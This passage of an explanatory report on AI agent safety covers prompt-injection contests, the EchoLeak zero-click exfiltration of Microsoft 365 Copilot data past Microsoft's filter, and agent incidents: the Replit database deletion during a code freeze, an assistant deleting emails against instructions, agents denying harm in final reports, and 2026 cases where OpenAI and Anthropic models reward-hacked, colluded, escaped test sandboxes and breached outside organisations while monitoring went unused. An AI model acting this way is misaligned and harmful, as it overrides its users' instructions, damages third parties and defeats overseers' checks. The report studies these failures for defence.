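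Success rates also depend on the setting. Single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 when it was operating a graphical interface, but all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. On OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. That test uses GPT-Red, the kind of automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so Gray Swan's outside result is probably the better guide.

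A fixed list of attacks tests a model against what people have already tried. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to a particular defence have easily beaten several defences with reported attack success rates of 0%. For this reason Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its results. In the coding test in the table of repeated attempts, Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts on Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. That version succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts on Opus 5, with at least one success in each of the 40 scenarios, and in 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1.

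Anthropic considers this a stress test, not a forecast, because Shade had trained on the same scenarios it was tested on. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent. But anyone can buy the email assistant, so an attacker could practise on a private copy. The stronger Shade result may therefore be more realistic for widely sold products than it seems, though the attacker still wouldn't know a customer's own settings and documents.

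### EchoLeak

Contests take place in simulated companies, but researchers have also shown several times that attacks work on finished products. Dziemian and colleagues cite demonstrations by Johann Rehberger on Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT in 2024, and on the agents Operator and Devin in 2025. The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security made public in June 2025.

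To answer an employee's questions, Microsoft 365 Copilot could read the employee's email, Teams chats and files, along with any internal SharePoint sites the employee was allowed to open. Aim showed that an outsider could exploit this by sending the employee one email. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the instructions in it and send internal material outside the company.

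Aim called EchoLeak a "zero-click" vulnerability because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The employee only had to use Copilot in the ordinary way. Microsoft had already restricted where Copilot's answers could send data and built in a filter to recognise injected instructions, but Aim's researchers got past both.

The attack could have exposed anything Copilot had gathered for the conversation, such as a draft contract, a salary list or an earlier chat. It could not reach documents the employee couldn't open, so a finance director's account would have been a much better target than a trainee's. It also would not have exposed all the company's files at once, because Copilot gathers only what seems relevant to a question.

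Microsoft rated EchoLeak as critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The flaw could have caused breaches of confidentiality, but Microsoft said that no customers had been affected, and Aim knew of none either. Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it was adding further layers of defence. It finished the fix about five months after Aim reported the problem.

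### Repairing a product and correcting a model

For EchoLeak to work, the outsider's email had to reach the inbox, Copilot had to retrieve it, the model had to follow its instructions, and the surrounding software had to let the data out. A vendor can stop the attack at any of these steps, only one of which happens inside the model. Microsoft did not explain in its public notice which step it had changed.

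A vendor can prevent anything in an answer from contacting an outside address. Programmers can write this as an ordinary rule, test it like any other code and install it for every customer on the same day. The rule applies however the attacker words the email, and it doesn't require changing the model's weights.

Correcting the model means training it not to follow such an email, and it is hard to confirm that the training has worked. Opus 5 seemed to resist 97% of attempts by one version of Shade but, with the same weights, gave way to nine in ten by the other. A later version of a model may also lose what an earlier one had learned. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's statement in November 2026 that the two new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks during development, which led the company to adjust what they refuse. Jailbreaks come from users rather than from strangers'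 emails, but models have to learn to resist both.

Repairing the product is not always better than correcting the model. A repair blocks one attack route in one product. The model will still follow instructions in a similar email, and any other vendors' products that use the same model are no safer than before. Even a partial correction to the model applies to every product built on it.

Some attacks do harm without sending anything to an outside address, so a rule about outside addresses would not stop them. In the scenario with the missed contract deadline, the assistant only marks a message as read and writes a summary, both routine tasks. The vendor could stop the assistant from marking messages, or require the user's approval each time, but the assistant would still write the summary, and it needs no permission to leave something out.

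Many vendors also add a second model, a measure that falls between the two kinds of repair because it doesn't require changing the agent's own weights. Anthropic's detectors for hidden instructions reduced the success rate of the stronger version of Shade on Opus 5 from 90.93% of attempts to 18.21%. But Shade still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios, because the detectors are also learned and make mistakes. In a browser test where a further classifier also blocked dangerous actions, attackers failed in all 110 scenarios against Fable 5.1, but their attacks had been developed against an older model and did not adapt to the safeguards.

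Safeguards can also interfere with one another. To keep Fable 5.1 from helping with dangerous hacking, Anthropic sends requests that look like hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger Shade, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were among them. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison is not entirely fair to Opus 4.8, because it received the requests that looked most like hacking, and the two models had almost the same low rate of successful attacks on the Gray Swan benchmark. Still, a safeguard against one kind of misuse seems to have made another kind of attack easier, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers affect each other.

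### How often attackers try

Contests and demonstrations cannot show how often attacks happen. A contest estimates the chance that a model acts badly when attacked, but calculating expected loss also requires the number of attacks, which has to come from another source. If an office receives ten hostile emails a month and its assistant follows 0.5% of them, the assistant will follow about one every 20 months, assuming no outside check stops it. If the office receives 1,000 a month, the assistant will follow about five a month, so the office's risk is 100 times greater at the same success rate.

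The 272,000 attempts in the 2026 contest don't help to choose between these figures, because people made them for a share of $40,000. Criminals, by contrast, may have little reason to learn how to attack clerks' email assistants if fake invoices still persuade enough clerks to pay. That could change quickly once somebody sells an attack message that works, or once assistants have access to things that clerks do not.

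EchoLeak has the same limitation. Aim's researchers went looking for a flaw and published the one they found, which proves that the route existed but not that anyone else used it. The lack of known victims is somewhat reassuring, since Microsoft runs the service and is well placed to look for signs of an attack. But victims can't be relied on to notice one. The 2026 contestants showed thousands of times that an agent can do what an attacker wants and then give its user a normal-looking reply, so some successful attacks may never be counted.

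## Incidents in real use, and what happened when they were rebuilt

Companies, journalists and users have reported hundreds of cases in which an AI agent caused harm or let an attacker cause it. Many of these cases involved no attacker. The reports show what goes wrong when a product has real permissions and real data, but they can't show how often attackers try or how many agents worked without trouble.

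### Three accidents

Replit sells a tool that builds software from plain-language descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an app. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but Replit's agent deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, and Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

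The agent then wrote that nobody could recover the data, but Lemkin restored it himself, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025). SaaStr thinks the biggest problem was that Replit used a single database for both development and the live site, which Lemkin had not realised. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it "should never be possible". Replit has since separated the development and live databases, which did not require retraining the model.

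The OpenClaw assistant that lost an instruction and deleted more than 200 emails belonged to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. TechBriefly (2026) reports that it had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. In February 2026 Yue connected it to her main inbox and told it to suggest deletions, adding "don't action until I tell you to". When it began deleting emails, she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

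Yue believes the size of the real inbox forced the assistant to condense its working text, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. If so, her weeks of testing could not have revealed the fault, because the test inbox never triggered it. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but did not know whether she had missed one.

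The third case exposed data instead of destroying it. In March 2026 a Meta engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent was supposed to show its answer only to the engineer, but posted it on the forum. The answer was wrong, and an employee acted on it. For almost two hours, employees could see company and user data they were not authorised to see, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

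Meta said that "no user data was mishandled". Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) adds that there was reportedly no evidence that anyone took advantage of the access, and that other security issues made the incident more severe. It was still a failure of confidentiality. A security executive quoted in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* points out that the agent did not need access to the exposed data to cause it, because a person trusted what the agent wrote.

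### From 253 reports to 199 incidents

Famous cases may not be typical, so Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University collected as many public reports as they could for a project called ROGUE-AI. They used AI agents to search the web and found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026.

They then compared each report with the most detailed source available, such as a company's own investigation. They confirmed 168 incidents as recorded and another 76 after correcting a detail, usually a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two involved a headline that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

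The researchers kept 199 of the 244 verified incidents, all of them cases in which the agent chose the action that caused the harm. They dropped failures of a vendor's own infrastructure, cases in which the agent did what a malicious owner wanted, and incidents that nobody could reproduce without training a model.

Researchers had demonstrated 89 of these as attacks on finished products. Another 72 had caused harm in real use, 28 came from developers' own evaluations, and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports. The demonstrated attacks and the real harm had very different causes. An attacker was involved in 88 of the 89 demonstrations, and 76 were prompt injections. Of the 72 cases of real harm, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injections.

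The most common cause of real harm was acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, folder, recipient or amount, which happened in 23 cases. One agent that managed a cryptocurrency wallet gave away tokens worth about $441,000 after confusing two units. In 21 cases the agent did roughly what its user had asked but took a drastic step that a human process would have held for approval. Some coding agents, for instance, published internal screenshots under their users' accounts. In 10 cases the agent went beyond its task, and in 7 it broke an explicit instruction. The Replit and OpenClaw incidents are among those 7, so they are less typical than their fame suggests.

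The harm also differed from what people usually picture as a security breach. Data was lost in 32 of the 72 cases and disclosed in only 10. In another 10, the agent escaped the environment meant to contain it.

### Whether accidents really outnumber attacks

Accidents are more likely than successful attacks to reach a catalogue of public reports. Someone who finds their database empty knows that something has gone wrong and often knows which agent did it. A thief who gets an assistant to forward a contract has every reason to keep quiet, and the victim may see only a normal reply. Security researchers look for attacks and publish the ones that work, which explains why nearly all the demonstrations involve an attacker.

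A second catalogue, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), contains 487 records from 2022 to September 2026. In 81 of them, an agent built on generative AI acted and a real party suffered harm. Of these 81 cases, 44 were attacks in the wild, 34 involved no attacker, and 3 came from researchers' own work. Attackers thus caused more than half of the cases, compared with 10 of 72 in ROGUE-AI's catalogue.

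The two projects cover different years and apply different rules. ROGUE-AI leaves out malicious owners and counts the 10 campaigns from threat reports separately, though including those campaigns would raise the attackers' share only from 14% to 24%. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, because their employer sells security products for agents. They warn that their counts do not measure how often agents fail. The safest conclusion is that accidents account for a large part of the known harm, but nobody knows whether they account for most of it.

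In ROGUE-AI's catalogue, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Many more people were using agents by then, and journalists were paying more attention, so the increase does not show that agents became more likely to cause incidents on their own.

AI models also did most of the labelling. Two models from different companies labelled each incident, and a third settled their disagreements on 134 incidents. One of the researchers checked 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with every label for attacker and cause. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of the catalogue.

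As a stricter check, a model relabelled the 72 cases of real harm without seeing the earlier labels. In 66 cases the two sets of labels matched on whether an attacker was involved, and in 55 they matched on the cause. Even if all six disagreements about attackers were attacks mislabelled as accidents, accidents would still account for 56 of the 72 cases. The ranking of causes is less certain, and the difference between 23 cases of wrong targets and 21 of unapproved steps means very little.

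### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

An incident report may describe an agent's actions correctly but give the wrong reason for them. To test the reported causes, Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the incidents as 108 offline experiments with invented data, then had current models make the decisions again. Their main example is the Replit deletion.

In the rebuild, the agent is told in its system prompt that a code freeze is in force. A user then reports that the search for executives in a demonstration app is broken. The tests and the live site share a database, as documented in a project file, and running the tests recreates the table of executives. An agent that repairs the search and runs the tests to check its work, as programmers normally do, therefore wipes 1,206 live records.

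The researchers also built a matched control, a second copy in which the tests use a temporary database. Everything else is the same, including the freeze, the broken search and the reason to run the tests. The effect of the hazard is

P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it)

where P stands for probability. The researchers estimate it by running the same model several times in both copies.

After each session, a program checks whether the records are still there instead of relying on the agent's account, which can be unreliable. Across all the rebuilds, Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and in 77 of them its final message omitted or denied the harm.

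Before testing any model, the researchers run two simple scripts through both copies. The reckless script must always cause the harm in the copy with the hazard and never in the copy without it, while the careful script must avoid the harm in both. A model from another company also checks that an agent doing the task normally would encounter the hazard, and that the builder hasn't added pressure or hints that the report doesn't mention.

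The five models the researchers tested wiped the live records in about half of their sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The rate varied widely, however. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna never wiped them in 66 sessions. When the researchers ran GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside their developers' own coding products, both asked for permission because of the freeze.

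The original agent may have reached the database in another way. In screenshots described by heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, it wrote that it had run a database command without permission after the database appeared empty, which is a different decision from running tests without checking what they will delete. However, The Register reports that Lemkin found Replit could not guarantee to run a unit test without deleting a database. The shared database was dangerous either way, but the rebuild is better evidence of that danger than of why the original agent broke the freeze.

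### How often the models repeated the harm

Across all 108 rebuilds, the five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. The table gives the rates for sessions with the hazard. A malicious component is an add-on or tool that was hostile from the start or that somebody changed after the user approved it.

| Model | All rebuilds | No attacker | Prompt injection | Malicious component |
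|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 20% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 26% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 31% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 29% | 28% | 67% |

Every model did more harm in the rebuilds without an attacker than in those with prompt injection, although the difference for DeepSeek's model was only one percentage point. This doesn't mean that attackers matter less than accidents, because malicious components were the most dangerous cause for every model. When the researchers pooled all the rebuilds with an attacker, three of the five models did more harm in those than in the rebuilds without one.

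The prompt injections were also mostly fixed texts. In 12 rebuilds of published attacks on products, including EchoLeak, the models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. Unlike ordinary hazards, real attackers adapt to a model, so the low rates for prompt injection probably understate the real risk more than the rates for accidents do.

A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on 63 of the rebuilds, with an uncertainty range of 9% to 18%. The five older models caused harm in 15% to 35% of sessions on the same 63, so the new model may be only slightly better than the best of them. Results for the other 45 rebuilds are missing, 30 because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies and 15 because of a set-up error.

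Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of their rebuilds, but they count a rebuild as reproduced if any model caused the harm even once. The five models caused it in 57 of the 108 rebuilds. Older or weaker models did so in another 23, which suggests that current models no longer make those mistakes. Another 16 reproduced the harm only after the researchers changed the rebuild, for instance by giving the agent more turns or restoring a product detail that the report had left out.

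Similar accidents still happen outside the laboratory. In July 2026 an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol deleted most of the files in an investor's home directory during a clean-up job, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reports.

### What the matched controls prove

The contrast between 18–33% and at most 1% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lower figure is partly a product of the design. The researchers built the controls so that the harm could not happen without the hazard, and they rejected any control in which even a reckless script could cause the harm. If the tests use a temporary database, an agent can run them carelessly a hundred times without wiping a live record. A rate close to zero is therefore almost no evidence of how careful the model is.

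The controls show that the task does not cause the harm by itself and that the program checking for harm does not raise false alarms. They also support the reports' claims about causes, since the deletion does not happen when the shared database is removed. But the rate of harm with the hazard present is the better measure of control over the model. The careful script avoided the harm under that condition, so the rate measures how often a model took a harmful step it could have avoided, though in some rebuilds the only safe choice may have been to stop and ask.

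That rate does not apply to ordinary work, because every rebuild copies a situation in which some agent had already failed. The researchers also chose one or two incidents from each combination of product type and cause, then added some others, so the average does not reflect how common each kind of accident is. In the expected-loss formula, 18% to 33% estimates the chance that the model acts badly once it meets such a hazard. The number of times it meets one is unknown, as is the number of attacks.

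Whether a model caused harm also depended mostly on the rebuild, which explains 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explain 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 of the rebuilds, and none did in 51. The researchers reran 15 rebuilds with GPT-5.6-luna, at least 30 times each. A clean-up script that reached the home directory led to harm in all 30 sessions, while the OpenClaw inbox deletion happened in none of 30. So an average harm rate of 18% can be mostly a mix of situations where the model nearly always fails and situations where it never does.

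Once someone has described a dangerous situation, a vendor can test a new model on it cheaply and get fairly consistent results. The researchers put the cost of running all the rebuilds on one model at between $0.54 and $47. But a model's clean record in 1,000 offices is only weak evidence that it will be safe in one that is set up differently, as Yue discovered when she moved from a test inbox to a real one.

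One rebuild involved Apple's iCloud, which can leave an empty placeholder on a computer in place of a file whose contents are stored online. An agent told to reorganise the files copies the placeholders and then deletes the originals, and a check that compares the copies with the originals finds nothing wrong. The researchers tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding products on this rebuild three times each, and both lost files every time. In nine other rebuilds of destructive actions, neither product caused any harm.

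### Warnings

To find out why the agents caused harm, Wang and colleagues took the rebuilds that each model failed most often and changed one thing at a time. Without any change, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions.

Harm fell for all five models when every tool result included a warning about both the hazard and its consequence. In the Replit rebuild, the warning was that the tests would delete the live database. With this warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only one of 40 sessions, and the other models' rates were at most 62%. A note that gave the fact without the consequence left harm at 58% to 82%, and an irrelevant note of the same length left it at 83% to 98%. An interruption alone did very little, so the warning's content must have mattered. Removing the pressure from the task also helped, especially with the two GPT models, and lowered the rate for GPT-5.6-sol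 to 16%.

Repeating the user's rule was much less effective, leaving the rate of harm at 67% to 80%. An agent can accept a rule against changing live data and still run the tests, because it has not recognized that the rule applies to them. In 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent never named the hazard before acting, although in 64 of them it had already read text that revealed the hazard. Another model identified this pattern by reading the transcripts, so the experiments are better evidence.

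A warning can only cover a hazard that its writer knows about. The researchers knew about the hazard because they had built it in. Replit could have warned its agent about the shared database, but if it had thought of the danger, it would have done better to separate the databases, as it later did. Warnings are more useful where a vendor cannot remove the hazard, such as on a computer full of cloud placeholders.

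### Approval and data-flow tracking

The researchers also tested defences suggested by the incident reports or the vendors' repairs. They then tried to get past many of these defences by presenting the same harmful action in a different form. The table shows the total number of harmful sessions across all five models.

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions after the action was disguised |
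|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
| Fixed checks on tools, such as allowed lists and spending caps | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |
| Approval by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | not tested |

Data-flow tracking software records where each piece of data came from and uses that record to decide where the agent may send it. Fixed checks, which look for a particular form of action, let harm through in 3.6% of ordinary sessions, but in 28% when the researchers disguised the action. Data-flow tracking held up better, probably because rewording a request does not change where the data came from.

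Asking the user for approval worked every time in the test, but the conditions were favorable. The simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for, and never got tired or clicked "yes" out of habit. By contrast, Information Age cites an Anthropic study in which about 20% of new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it approve everything automatically, and that share rose to more than 40% over time. The test was also fairly small, with 27 sessions for each model, most of which repeated the same few situations.

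These defences can also keep agents from finishing tasks. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with approval on, compared with 94 of 234 with no defence. The other four models finished a larger share of tasks with approval than without, so approval doesn't necessarily make an agent less useful. The comparison is rough because the tasks with approval differed from those without.

Yue had told the assistant to get her approval, but it could lose that instruction when it condensed its working text. It could not have lost the approval step this way if the mail software itself had held every deletion until she clicked a button. At Meta, a similar step before posting would have given the engineer a chance to read the answer before anyone else acted on it.

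### Mistakes and lack of control

Meta blamed the engineer who followed the agent's advice. Its spokesperson told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", and that the engineer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks. According to Information Age, Amazon also blamed human error for a 13-hour outage in December 2025, after its coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live environment to fix a problem.

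Meta's explanation has some merit. A colleague can also give bad advice on a forum, and a script written by a person would wipe a shared database just as thoroughly. ROGUE-AI had no human participants, so it cannot show that a careful engineer would have done better than the models in the same situations. But Meta's explanation omits that the agent published its answer without approval, so the engineer who had asked for the analysis never got to decide whether the answer was fit to post.

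Most of the 72 cases do not show a lack of control in the sense of an agent defying its user or pursuing its own aims. Only 7 mainly involved breaking an explicit instruction, and the experiments with warnings suggest that many agents lacked a fact or failed to see why it mattered. The AI Incident Database marks the Replit deletion (*Incident 1152*) as unintentional, and its automatic classification puts the deletion under "lack of capability or robustness".

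However, control also includes the ability to direct a model, and by that standard the accidents were failures of control, though much more ordinary ones than the word "rogue" in the headlines about Meta suggests. No vendor wants an agent that wipes live records while checking a repair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could nearly always avoid such harm when a warning spelled out the consequence, so it could behave safely. But its training had not made it reliably look for the danger by itself, and repeating the rule did not make up for this.

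The evidence on prediction is more mixed. Nobody foresaw what Yue's assistant would do in her real inbox, but the rebuilds show that many failures are regular enough to predict once someone knows which situation to test. These failures are more like undiscovered bugs than random acts, although no one could find them by reading the code.

Lack of information doesn't explain every harmful action either. The researchers replayed the first harmful step of 208 sessions, changing one piece of the text each time. In 42 sessions, 37 of them by Gemini 3.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model kept taking the step in at least four of five attempts. No change halved the harm in these sessions, not even a warning about the hazard immediately before the decision. A vendor that uses such a model cannot rely on warnings and has to block the action in the surrounding software.

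## AI models that entered other organisations' systems in 2026

The agents that wiped Jason Lemkin's database and Summer Yue's inbox damaged data that their own users had given them access to. In 2026 several AI developers discovered that their models had entered the systems of organisations with no connection to the models' work. By the usual definitions these were security breaches, and no attacker had tricked the models into them. But most of the models were being trained or tested, with fewer safeguards than products released to customers, so people disagree about what the incidents mean for those products.

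### Who was affected

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test left their restricted environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models obtained a limited amount of private data and some of Hugging Face's credentials. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, though not its customers' data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI established four days later that its own models were responsible.

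OpenAI then searched its records for similar behaviour. By early October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was still working through about 50 petabytes of data, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*. The known activity varies widely in severity. The Hugging Face intrusion is still the most severe case OpenAI has found. In a minor case, Fortune (2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher.

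One notice went to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had entered a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not write to the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody dealt with it for almost 36 hours.

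The damage seems to have been small. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The delay caused much of the anger. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by it, and that investigators would also look at why the government's systems had missed the breach.

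OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, including some that was not public, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At the parliamentary inquiry, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that one affected agency might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. The government is considering compulsory reporting of such incidents. OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome that, and had argued earlier that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing them, Fortune (2026) reports.

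The Hugging Face case led Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during hacking exercises, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth, from January. In the incident with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a live database containing several hundred rows of data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed within about an hour, though Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new packages. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

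Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian report from bzh.life. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar case.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested AI agents on one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm, according to IT Brief UK.

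### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI names four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the Hugging Face incident. The first is reward hacking. Most of the activity came from an internal research model. During a training run that contributed to this model, attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems became more common, and the training reinforced them. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more inclined to do the same in the test.

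The second is persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 hacking problems. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems that agents discussed with one another during the incident, so an unsolved problem was about 47 times as likely to come up as a previously solved one. This ratio does not prove that impossible tasks caused the intrusion, because an agent that is stuck has more reason to ask for help. But Fortune (2026) reports that the worst behaviour came when agents had a potentially impossible task and a great deal of time and reasoning to spend on it.

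Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed. They had obtained it by cheating and expected the scoring program to check how they got it. OpenAI's program made no such check, so the intrusion earned them nothing, and OpenAI had not asked for it either. The agents acted on a mistaken idea of how the scoring worked.

The other two patterns concern cooperation. OpenAI trains some agents to divide work among themselves, and it believes that agents meant to work alone carried this habit into the test. The agents also adopted one another's goals, and at least one dropped its objections after another agent told it to go ahead.

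METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) supports much of this account. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face, despite recognising that it was outside their task. Agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible problem by accident. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates in a summary with the same title that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, which means the behaviour was not confined to an experimental model.

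METR took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment. However, OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact non-public information, and the investigators had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some agents refused to take part when they saw what the others were doing. Most of the agents ran on the same model, so a single clean run would have been little guide to what the next would do.

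According to CyberScoop, the earliest relevant activity came in May, from a model in training that was working on a spreadsheet task rather than a hacking task. The task referred to files stored online, but the model had no internet access, so it could not complete the task as written. OpenAI had not intended this.

OpenAI staff missed chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on this evaluation. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate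 may be a little generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors knowing what had happened.

OpenAI's explanation covers two factors in the expected-loss formula. Training had raised the chance that a model would act badly, and the missing safeguards had raised the chance that nothing would stop it. The company has since stopped and restarted parts of its training, added isolation and monitoring, and begun rewarding models for stopping when they recognise that a task is broken.

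### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

Anthropic first blamed a misconfiguration that had left its partner's test environment connected to the internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. In July the company called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as intended. It thought the models had "arguably reasonably" assumed that real systems were part of the exercise. It was also somewhat optimistic because its most recent model had stopped once it identified its target as real.

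Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) identified two faults in the models in addition to the operational failure. By September, Anthropic had a fuller assessment and called these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. A model with biased reasoning interprets evidence in whatever way justifies what it is doing. A reckless model keeps trying to finish its task even when this could cause harm. The company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

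Much of the new evidence came from replays, in which researchers restarted recorded runs at chosen points, changed some of the text and watched what the model did next. They also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results it had received during its incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps in the original run.

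This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies were answering a direct question, whereas the original model had to raise the matter itself. In a more informative experiment, researchers added evidence that the system was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. This raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged the possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it carried on in about 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. Only telling it outright that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

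Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference. It acted against the target in about 69% of unmodified replays, in 23% when a notice on the system said that access was not permitted, and in none when the operator's instructions prohibited it. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it always correctly answered that nobody had, but it almost never considered the question unprompted.

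The replays also undermined Anthropic's reason for optimism. When researchers restarted the most recent model at the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time, so its good behaviour in the real incident may have been mostly luck.

A reminder of the rules helped only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a harmful step came immediately after researchers told it which systems were in scope. It stopped 40% of the time when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the step. Mythos 5 still had the reminder in its context, whereas Yue's assistant had lost its instruction altogether. A vendor therefore can't assume that a model will follow an instruction as reliably near the end of a long job as at the start.

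The fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, fits the original diagnosis better. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from doing so. It tried to give up seven more times and eventually broke into a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. The model behaved recklessly, but a working exit would probably have ended the run before the break-in.

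### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic found several likely contributors to the biased reasoning, but no single root cause. Many of its training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean towards concluding that it is in one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real. That was true in training, but the habit became dangerous outside simulations.

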